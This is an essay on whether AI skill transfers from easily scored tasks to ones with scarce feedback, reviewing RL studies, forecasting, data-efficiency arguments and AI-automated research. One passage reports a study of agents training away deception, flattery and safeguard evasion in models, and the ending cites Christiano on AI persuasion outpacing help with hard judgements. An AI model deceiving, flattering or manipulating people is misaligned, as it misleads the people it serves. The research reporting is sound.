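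Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to remain bad at predicting infrequent and surprising events such as revolutions, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). Their view is consistent with the cup, but progress in AI is a more relevant test because it keeps producing unprecedented events. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Problems that year, and in September OpenAI announced its solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes. These underestimates may be one large mistake rather than many, since all the questions depend on the same underlying trend.

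Governments also need to know what would happen if they chose differently. The essay reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on questions such as "if this happens, how likely is that?" Even a good answer may reflect confounding, for example if voters turn to the opposition because the economy is already failing. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows. This could show whether a system can tell causation from correlation in the game, though real countries are harder to predict.

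Forecasts of events decades away get hardly any feedback. The essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI system whether Americans would have half as many respiratory infections by 2040. Within five minutes, the system had read the research and given a 7 percent probability, with sensible reasons. Nobody can score this forecast until 2040, and even then a single outcome will be only weak evidence of whether 7 percent was a better answer than 15 percent.

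Chandak and colleagues evaluated forecasts that reach as far as 2028 by checking whether a model's answers were consistent with one another, as a substitute for comparing them with outcomes. They found that training reduced one measure of inconsistency by 44 percent. An earlier study had found that consistent models also tend to be more accurate on questions with known answers. But a perfectly consistent model can still be wrong. For example, it could give war a 1 percent chance and peace a 99 percent chance when the real risk of war is 20 percent.

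In principle, developers could train a model only on text written before 1950 and ask it about 1975. They would have to keep all later text out of the training data, and the model would have less to learn from. The test would also be small, because only five separate 25-year periods fit between 1900 and 2025. A developer could ask thousands of questions about each period, but the answers would depend on the same wars, depressions and inventions.

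## Whether skill carries over from tasks with cheap feedback to tasks without it

An AI system that can't practise a task may still do it well if skills from other tasks carry over. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Arvind Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, which funds research and charities, discussed how far this could go. Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. A system that books travel, for example, has to learn from real failures. Its developers have to wait for those failures, and customers may not want to suffer them.

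Cotra asked what would happen if practice on games, code and simulations transferred to tasks where feedback is hard to get. Hypothetically, she suggested, a system that had made 10 million attempts at video games might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer would be evidence against his speed limit. He would be most convinced if developers trained a system almost entirely in a laboratory to do something in the real world, such as drive, plan a wedding or draft a legal complaint after talking to the client. Cotra pointed out that transfer is hard to test because it requires knowing what a model has already practised, and outsiders don't know this.

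Skill could carry over in at least three ways. Reasoning that a model learns in mathematics might also work in medicine or law. The model might pick up general habits, such as checking its work. Or it might get better at learning, so that instructions and a few examples are enough for a new task.

### From mathematics to other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models trained to reason. For most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other subjects. Training method predicted transfer better than model size or family did. Models trained with RL usually improved outside mathematics too, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at ordinary tasks.

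To isolate the effect of the training method, Huan and colleagues trained two copies of the same pretrained model on the same mathematics problems. They trained one to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions and the other using RL with an answer key. The table shows their scores in percent.

| Test | Before training | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
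| Science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The planning scores are a reason for caution, because they rose about sixfold with both imitation and RL, and mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught the model that much about planning. The model had only been pretrained, so it may often have failed to answer in the required form until some kind of training taught it to. This explanation works less well for programming and medicine, where imitation lowered the scores and RL raised them. But the medical gain is under three points, and much of RL's advantage on ordinary tasks came from harming performance less. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's choice of words much less than imitation did.

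*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a similar problem with formatting. Its models practised finding counterexamples, which are cases that prove a general claim false. Their score on a standard mathematics test rose from 13 percent to 55 percent after imitation, then to 65 percent after RL. Much of the gain from imitation came from learning to write the answer where the scoring program reads it. The ten-point gain from RL is better evidence of transfer, but only from one kind of mathematics to another.

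In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between checkable and open-ended tasks more directly. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the source of the reward separately. The conversation score is the percentage of a trained model's answers that an AI judge preferred to another model's.

| Practice | Reward | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
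|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 |
| Open-ended requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Practice on open-ended requests improved a model's mathematics almost as much as practice on mathematics did, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. Practice on mathematics with an answer key produced about 70 percent of the gain that open-ended practice did on one conversation test, and 45 percent on a second. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from a wider range of subjects, did only about as well in conversation as the one that had practised mathematics alone.

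If practice on open-ended requests improves a model's mathematics as much as practice on mathematics problems does, neither can have taught it much new mathematics. Yin and colleagues checked the errors and found that most of the improvement came from better reasoning rather than formatting. The practice probably made the model better at using what it already knew, as in the experiment where training only 13 numbers produced most of the gain. This kind of improvement carries over easily, but only to tasks for which pretraining has already supplied the knowledge, such as ordinary conversation. Yin and colleagues also found that practice on mathematics helped slightly more with the hardest competition problems.

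### Whether RL adds abilities

How much RL can transfer depends partly on whether it teaches models anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it mostly doesn't. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solvable if any attempt succeeded.

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any given attempt. After RL, it always solves 50 of them and never solves the others. With one attempt at each problem, the average number it solves has risen from 5 to 50. But with 256 attempts at each, the original model would solve practically all 100, while the trained one would still solve only 50.

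Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern across tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test with 128 attempts per problem, the original model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than the trained one. Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the original model's answers to 25 school arithmetic problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, however, did increase the number of problems it could solve.

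*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 arithmetic problems that a model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. When the original model tried each problem 64 times, it solved all 29. Longer training did produce a modest further improvement in reasoning.

Even if RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, that gain matters a great deal for tasks without a checker. A programmer can run 256 attempts through a set of tests and keep the one that works, but a model that gives the right diagnosis once in 256 attempts is useless to a patient, who has no such test to pick it out.

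In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for a task that a model could learn only through RL. They invented a small programming language for puzzles based on an old browser game about sorting robots, so the pretraining data could not have included solutions. On one family of puzzles, the original model failed all 128 attempts at every test problem, and ordinary pass/fail training did not help, as expected.

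The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and later switched back to pass/fail. For about 450 more updates, the model solved less than 1 percent of the puzzles. Then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100 percent. The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit never led to a full solution. The result is a good counterexample to the claim that RL can't go beyond the original model, but it required a graded automatic score, which tasks without readily available feedback lack.

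In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models in three rounds. In each round, they found about 20 problems that a model could barely solve or narrowly failed to solve, had it imitate a teacher's solutions, and then used RL. The average share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher, so this is weaker evidence that RL discovers solutions by itself, but it does suggest that RL can improve a model substantially with only a few examples.

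Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the two sides are describing models with different starting points. Qu taught small models two operations on a five-digit number. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, with 9 becoming 2. Applied in that order, they turn 52817 into 28175 and then 58175. Qu tested the models on series of two to four operations that included both. The table gives the results for one model, in percent.

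| What the model learned before RL | First attempt, before and after RL | Within 64 attempts, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, plus 100 examples of combining them | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| Both, plus 300 examples of combining them | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |

With 300 examples of combining the operations, RL mainly made the model more reliable, as Yue and colleagues would expect. With 100, it also greatly increased the number of problems the model could solve at all. With none, the model learned nothing from RL, although it could carry out each operation perfectly. A different model that had seen only the two separate operations did learn, and Qu found that it had occasionally solved a few of the training problems before RL began. The task is artificial and the models are small, but the results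 fit both Yue and colleagues' findings and the replies.

### New combinations and new strategies

Much professional work combines familiar skills in unfamiliar ways, so skills could transfer widely if models can do the same. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained four models on pairs of mathematics problems in which solving one required the answer to the other, then tested them on chains of three. The smallest model solved 69 percent of the chains after training on pairs, compared with 40 percent after ordinary training. The largest solved 78 percent, compared with 58 percent.

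Sun and colleagues found similar transfer in programming. They trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, each with a single complication such as gravity or a moving box. The trained model then wrote correct simulations with two complications 60 to 70 percent of the time, which the original model almost never did. Its success rate on the familiar kinds of simulation fell from at least 70 percent at the basic level to under 10 percent at the hard level. The rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different idea, such as finding the starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path exactly.

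The earlier mathematics study *OMEGA* (2025) found less success with combining skills. After training, models often solved over 69 percent of the problems that tested each skill separately, but this did not reliably help them with problems that required both. The solve rate on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in code because a programmer can join two working pieces, while a mathematician may have to invent a step that belongs to neither skill.

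These experiments used small models, and GPT-6 Astra's solutions to open Erdős problems suggest that larger models can find new arguments. But those problems had an exact checker. In company strategy, a model with a new idea could not quickly find out whether the idea was good.

### The habit of checking

Cotra thinks that AI systems fail at long tasks partly because they are bad at noticing and correcting their own errors. If a system gets each step of a 20-step task right 95 percent of the time, it will complete the whole task only 36 percent of the time. If it could notice and fix four out of five of its errors, it would get each step right 99 percent of the time and complete the whole task 82 percent of the time. A habit of noticing and fixing errors could therefore reduce the need to practise each kind of task until errors are rare.

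There is some evidence that models can learn such habits. According to Qu, Gandhi and colleagues identified four habits that help a model improve through RL: checking results, going back after a mistake, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the answer. Models without these habits improved less under the same training, and giving them more text that demonstrated the habits helped considerably. Huan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics made their model more likely to use words such as "but" and "so", which suggests that it had learned something about reasoning in general.

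However, checking only works if an error leaves some sign. A faulty program often crashes, but a travel agent's software can book a flight to the wrong Portland without any error message, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the traveler is at the airport.

A system can also miss an error because it misunderstands the situation. Narayanan plays rock-paper-scissors with new models and lets them go first, so he always wins. When he asked one why he was so good, it suggested that he could read robot minds. It had not understood that players are supposed to move at the same time, which is impossible in a chat. By 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini recognised that he was choosing moves to beat it, but was still confused about taking turns. Narayanan guessed that better reasoning would not make up for poor understanding of context, although he said an experiment could change his mind.

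He also thinks the consequences of errors matter, separately from the difficulty of collecting data. A research assistant that makes a mistake in a report is still useful because the reader can check it, but a shopping assistant that spends the user's money on the wrong thing is much less useful. Transfer would therefore have to make systems very reliable, as well as fairly capable, before people would use them for tasks like shopping.

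### Learning an unfamiliar task on the spot

People who start a new job usually learn it from instructions and a few examples. A model that could do this as well as people do would need little practice data for each task. Narayanan suggested testing whether a model can learn a language from a phrasebook when its training data contained none of that language. Cotra had read about one such test, in which the model did not become fluent. She had looked for good measurements of this ability and found it hard to confirm that a model was learning something rather than remembering it.

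ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a more recent attempt. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. The best AI model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the foundation's standard software. Astra scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The lower score is fairer to compare with other models' scores, but the gap suggests that much of Astra's remaining difficulty was in keeping track of what it had found out.

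This is the best evidence so far that models are getting better at learning unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI does not publish what Astra practised on, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from transfer. Small games have exact rules, instant scores and free resets, so a developer could easily have built thousands of similar ones for training once the test became known. The foundation keeps the scored games out of public view, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them. Even if Astra had practised on similar games, its score shows transfer to new ones. But feedback is easy to get in all of these games, and a lawyer's or manager's work differs from them much more than the games differ from each other.

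### Time horizons and persuasion

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that time horizons have been growing exponentially in domains other than software, but that their lengths differ. METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If two domains differed by two orders of magnitude, a model with a ten-hour horizon in software could have a six-minute horizon in another kind of work. If skill transferred completely, the model would be about equally good at ten-hour tasks in both.

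The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI* describes a test of simple computer tasks, such as changing a setting, from the time when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. People typically took less than two minutes and succeeded about 73 percent of the time, while the best AI systems succeeded little more than 40 percent of the time. Those scores are old, but they show that skill at long programming tasks had not fully carried over even to other work on a computer.

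The similar growth rates could mean that better reasoning helps in every domain, or that developers have been collecting more data for all of them. Measurements of finished models can't distinguish between these explanations. METR also warns that its time horizons describe the work of someone new to a job, and that an experienced employee can do much more in the same time. Experienced employees often know facts about a particular company or client that are in no training data, so a model would have to learn them after deployment.

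AI already does very well at persuasion, which is a messier task. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers. Nobody can write an answer key for a persuasive conversation, so this looks like a case of skill carrying over from tasks that are easier to score.

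But models have had unusually good preparation for persuasion. Pretraining data includes an enormous number of arguments, advertisements and appeals, and training on human ratings rewards answers that people like, which is probably a related skill. Feedback is also fast, because researchers can ask people their opinions right after a conversation or count their donations. The result shows that a task can be open-ended and still have plentiful data. It is weaker evidence about tasks such as preventing a war, where a negotiator has to be persuasive and also know which agreement will last.

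### How much data people and AI systems need

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models still learn each skill from masses of data about that skill. As evidence, he cites job advertisements from companies that supply training data, including ones for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic company filings, and consultants to write market research. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and rubrics and explain their reasoning. The model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

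He also thinks data explains why freely available models are only about four months behind the leading ones. A competitor can copy a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but can't copy the details of how its developer trained it. He argues that catching up would be harder if those details mattered most. This is plausible, though competitors can also learn a lot from published papers and from staff who change employers.

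Patel then compares how much data people and models need. A person who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour will have taken in about 200 million by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference, though by his figures it could be anywhere from 50,000 times, at 10 trillion tokens, to a million times, at 200 trillion. He adds that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complicated, open-ended work by themselves.

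One objection is that evolution gave people a head start equivalent to pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1 or 2 percent codes for proteins, while a leading model takes up terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to contain a trained brain, although it could contain good rules for learning. He also argues that a head start would not explain why a pretrained model still needs so much data for each additional skill, when an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

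Another objection is that people also learn from everything they see and feel. Patel estimates that counting this would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which still leaves a large gap. He also points out that people who are blind or deaf from birth miss much of this information but are just as intelligent.

A larger model also needs less data, and the human brain has perhaps 20 times as many connections as a leading model has adjustable values. Patel uses a formula from DeepMind's 2022 study of Chinchilla, a language model, to argue that size can't explain the difference. It predicts a model's error from its number of adjustable values N and its number of training tokens D:

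error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E, A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. When a developer divides computing power between N and D in the best way, the term with N is about 0.82 times as large as the term with D. An infinitely large model would have no N term at all, so its D term could be 1.82 times as large for the same error. With β at 0.28, that would allow

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

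times less data. Patel gives a factor of about ten. Either figure is tiny compared with the difference between people and models. The formula describes one way of training, though, and a better method could have different constants.

Patel's comparison is strong evidence that models learn inefficiently from scratch. It is less informative about transfer, which depends on how much extra data a model needs for a new skill once it has learned many others. His evidence about transfer is what developers buy, but they might pay hundreds of lawyers even if ten were enough to train a competent model, because customers will pay more for an excellent one. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gains in mathematics and code, while conversation kept improving with more practice. But their model had already read a great deal about all of these subjects. A fairer test of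 Cotra's suggestion would remove one profession from a model's training data and count how many examples the model needed to learn it.

Patel himself thinks this inefficiency may not matter much commercially. A company has to teach a model accounting only once, and can then spread the cost over billions of uses. This works for common tasks that experts can demonstrate, but it would not work for preventing banking crises, because there are too few to learn from and experts disagree about what to do.

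## How far data-intensive AI can reach: the competing forecasts

Most people who forecast the future of AI agree that some tasks supply far more practice data than others. They disagree about how fast developers can fill the gaps and whether a sufficiently capable AI system would need the missing data.

### Learning inside real organisations

In a 2025 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would transform the economy, but over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing.

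If so, adoption is part of the learning process. Firms start to use a product, developers learn what to fix from its failures, and the better product attracts more firms. More computing power can speed up the fixing, but firms decide how fast to adopt, and they will be slow to hand over work where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan's example is the self-driving car, which took decades.

*What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, compares AI to electricity. Factory owners first tried replacing the steam engine with an electric power source and keeping everything else, which didn't work well. It took them about 40 years to learn to put power wherever they needed it and rearrange the factory around the assembly line. If AI follows this pattern, some of the data it needs doesn't exist yet. Nobody can record how an insurance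 company runs when AI handles most claims until a company has reorganised itself to work that way.

The keynote also explains why a high average score may not persuade a firm to adopt an AI agent. An agent with 70 percent accuracy may always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, which a firm can safely give it. It may instead fail unpredictably at any task 30 percent of the time, which makes it hard to use for anything important. Narayanan's team found that the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

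In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) expects that if AI took over all of AI research inside a data centre, the resulting systems would keep improving on their own tests but disappoint outside. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. For most jobs, he argues, the written record contains advice about the work rather than the work itself, as if AlphaZero had to learn chess from commentary without seeing any games. Programming is the main exception, because a program is text. Learning more from each example wouldn't help where there are no examples, and a simulator couldn't supply them, because nobody knows what customers want until they choose.

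Reed warns that his claims are bombastic, and parts of the argument look too strong. People, too, often start a new job without any records of it, and they learn as they go. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could develop a better method of learning on the job, because they would lack varied problems to test it on. But they could test it on any game, program or simulated world that a computer can generate. Rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games suggests that such practice may help a good deal.

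Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is harder to test. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that it concerns the effects of AI rather than its abilities, so they don't think a disappointing model should strengthen it or a breakthrough weaken it. They do make two definite predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reason that forecasting, unlike chess, gains little from extra computation, so skilled people are already close to the limit of accuracy.

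Both predictions look less likely to hold than they did in 2025. An AI system has since won the Metaculus Cup, and other AI systems raised far more money for charity than professional canvassers did. Neither result settles the matter, because the first prediction applies particularly to teams of trained forecasters with simple software, and a gift to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests. According to a commenter in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said that he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

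### Abundant signals

Silver and Sutton agree that AI has to learn by acting in the world, but they expect such learning to make AI far more capable. They argue that rewards will be plentiful once agents are connected to the world, and they list more than twenty quantities that could serve as rewards, including sales, error rates and energy consumption.

Chatbots have mostly learned from short exchanges and carried little over from one to the next. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn from one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years. A health agent, for example, could track its user's sleep and activity through a wearable device and keep adjusting its advice. They predict that AI trained this way will outperform every human in many domains, because it could test people's mistaken ideas against the world instead of inheriting them.

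Their case is strongest for products with many users and quick results. If a million people use the health agent, it can try two kinds of bedtime advice tonight and compare how they slept in the morning. But it would have to wait years to learn whether either kind prevents heart attacks. A company may record its sales every minute but change its strategy only every few years, so even a huge sales database may contain only a handful of tests of strategy.

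Silver and Sutton concede that a new drug will still need trials that take time, and they suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI's self-improvement. They are therefore closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than they first appear. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how many valuable tasks give quick results and how freely people will let agents act.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, tries to estimate how much faster science would go with "powerful AI". By this he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He lists five things that would limit it:

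- the speed of the outside world: cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones;
- missing data: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them;
- complexity: in a chaotic system, even an enormous increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly;
- people: laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone rule out many shortcuts;
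- the laws of physics.

To illustrate the first limit, suppose a project takes 12.5 years: ten years of thinking and preparation, then five consecutive six-month experiments. An AI that does the thinking and preparation 100 times faster cuts the total to 2.6 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for experiments. Making the AI even faster would hardly help, but if better judgement lets it skip two of the experiments, the total falls to 1.6 years.

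Amodei expects AI to find ways round most of the limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace slow animal experiments. He estimates that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Because most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI systems could work on them at once.

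This is a reasonable argument that biology would benefit from more intelligence, but it doesn't establish a factor of ten. Missed opportunities are much easier to recognise afterwards. A scientist who makes several discoveries may also have had better equipment and more funding.

Amodei and Narayanan disagree most clearly about clinical trials. Narayanan says that trials of new treatments often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of people, and that no computation in a laboratory will change this. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Covid vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months. He thinks about a year could be enough for a good drug.

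Amodei is right that a large effect takes far fewer cases to confirm than a small one, as with strategies for banking crises. But researchers testing a drug also have to check for harm. To be 95 percent confident that a side effect kills no more than one patient in 1,000, they need to treat about 3,000 patients without such a death, however well the drug works. They also have to wait long enough for slow side effects to appear.

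Ageing is harder still. Amodei thinks a doubling of the human lifespan is possible within his forecast period of 5 to 10 years, but admits that people might not know by then whether it had happened. He hopes for biological measurements of ageing that remain reliable when researchers design treatments to improve the readings. The CAST trial, in which drugs corrected a warning sign but killed patients, shows how hard it can be to know whether a measurement will remain reliable.

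### Whether AI could remove the frictions

A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, doubts that anyone can be confident that most of the limits Amodei describes are fixed. The commenter argues that AI could put more intellectual labour into getting round them than civilisation has ever put into anything.

Some writers on AI go further and expect advanced AI to deploy itself. Their best argument is that skilled workers already remove many of the obstacles that slow down new technology. Consultants fit software to a company's habits, salespeople win over customers, scientists design safer experiments, and lobbyists get rules changed. These workers are scarce and expensive, but a sufficiently advanced AI could do all of their jobs in as many copies as needed, and the copies could share what they learned. Firms that used it would outcompete those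 that didn't, so adoption could be very fast even if nobody planned it.

This is a good reply to the electricity comparison, because an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. It works less well for obstacles that don't come from a shortage of labour. A million AI scientists could design a better trial in an afternoon, but patients would still take months to recover or die. People can also refuse to take part or forbid an experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor say in AI as Normal Technology that many limits on AI are, and should be, outside the system, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. They note that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Supporters of the self-deployment view accept that mistrust and regulation could slow AI, but think people would have to act before it arrived.

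The argument also depends on much of what is in dispute. An AI that could quickly learn any consultant's or lobbyist's job would already have solved the problem of learning where data is scarce. The argument is about what might happen after someone builds such a system, and it provides little reason to think present methods will produce one. Less capable systems will probably come first, which would give institutions some time to adapt.

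### AI research as a test case

AI research is a useful place to compare these forecasts because it needs few physical experiments and its customers are the AI companies themselves. If frictions were the main obstacle, AI should progress very quickly there. But a computer can score only part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the work into engineering, such as writing code and supervising training runs, and research, which includes deciding what to try.

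AI does very well on tasks that can be scored. Anthropic regularly gives its new models code that trains a small AI model, and asks them to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. This doesn't mean that research went 52 times as fast, and the figure depends on how slow the original code was.

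The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes another Anthropic result, in which nine copies of Claude worked on a safety problem for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and closed 97 percent of a performance gap. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. The article calls the project open-ended because the agents chose their own hypotheses, but they had a numerical score to improve.

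Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI on ten known kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round safety rules. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time, and shared the results. A run lasted up to 48 hours. The score on each benchmark was

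share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60 percent but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't make up for ignoring one benchmark by doing well on the others.

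For all ten kinds of behaviour, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents had only one benchmark to work with, the improvements didn't generalise. The agents needed several good measures of each problem, which somebody else had already built.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The people had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Not counting the chips used for training, five agents still cost less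 for 48 hours (at most $960, at $4 an hour each) than one person did for eight hours ($1,200).

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that has no automatic score. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent, also based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model access and additional computing power to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the results and gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

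The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to the original authors'. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, concluded that the ideas were wrong, and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, which was not their worst category.

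The agents failed even though they received plenty of criticism. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and were never told that a draft was good enough. The reviewers found many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better study. They seem to have lacked the judgement to use the feedback. Practice might improve that judgement, but each attempt would take days and need an expert to grade it.

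| Task | Who or what scored it | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | Running time and automatic checks | From about 3 to 52 times as fast in 11 months | Anthropic, about its own models |
| One scored safety problem | Share of a performance gap closed | 97%, against 23% for two people | Anthropic, about its own models |
| Ten kinds of bad behaviour | Benchmarks, some graded by AI | Improvement on an unseen benchmark for all ten | Chen and colleagues, who have ties to Anthropic |
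| Two open research questions | The original authors | 2 and 1 out of 6 | Kirgis and colleagues, who include Narayanan and Kapoor |

The last two rows are especially informative because both results came from the same underlying model. The comparison is still imperfect, partly because improving on an untrained small model is easier than writing a paper for a leading conference. There were also only two papers, and the reviewers, who knew that AI had written them, may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways, but developers have since released stronger models, some of which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test.

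Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks from September 2026, found no sustained doubling of the company's pace of research. This is also self-reported, though a company eager to impress investors would have little reason to understate its progress. It is compatible with huge gains in engineering. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

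1 / (1 − f)

Narayanan estimates in AI as Normal Technology that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. Doing that third instantly would make the whole job 1.5 times as fast. AI would have to take over half the work to double the pace, but taking over 90 percent would make the job ten times as fast.

The evidence so far therefore fits the speed-limit view better than the view that AI will remove all frictions, even in a field with few physical obstacles. But it supports only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. The agents' judgement was weak, but a better model's might not be, and nothing in these experiments suggests that this improvement would take decades.

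### Christiano's argument about measurable goals

If AI improves fastest at whatever can be scored, its abilities may become dangerously uneven, as Paul Christiano described in his 2019 post *What Failure Looks Like*. Someone trying to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and see which ones work, but someone helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't learn by trial and error in the same way, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Better trial-and-error learning therefore increases the persuader's advantage.

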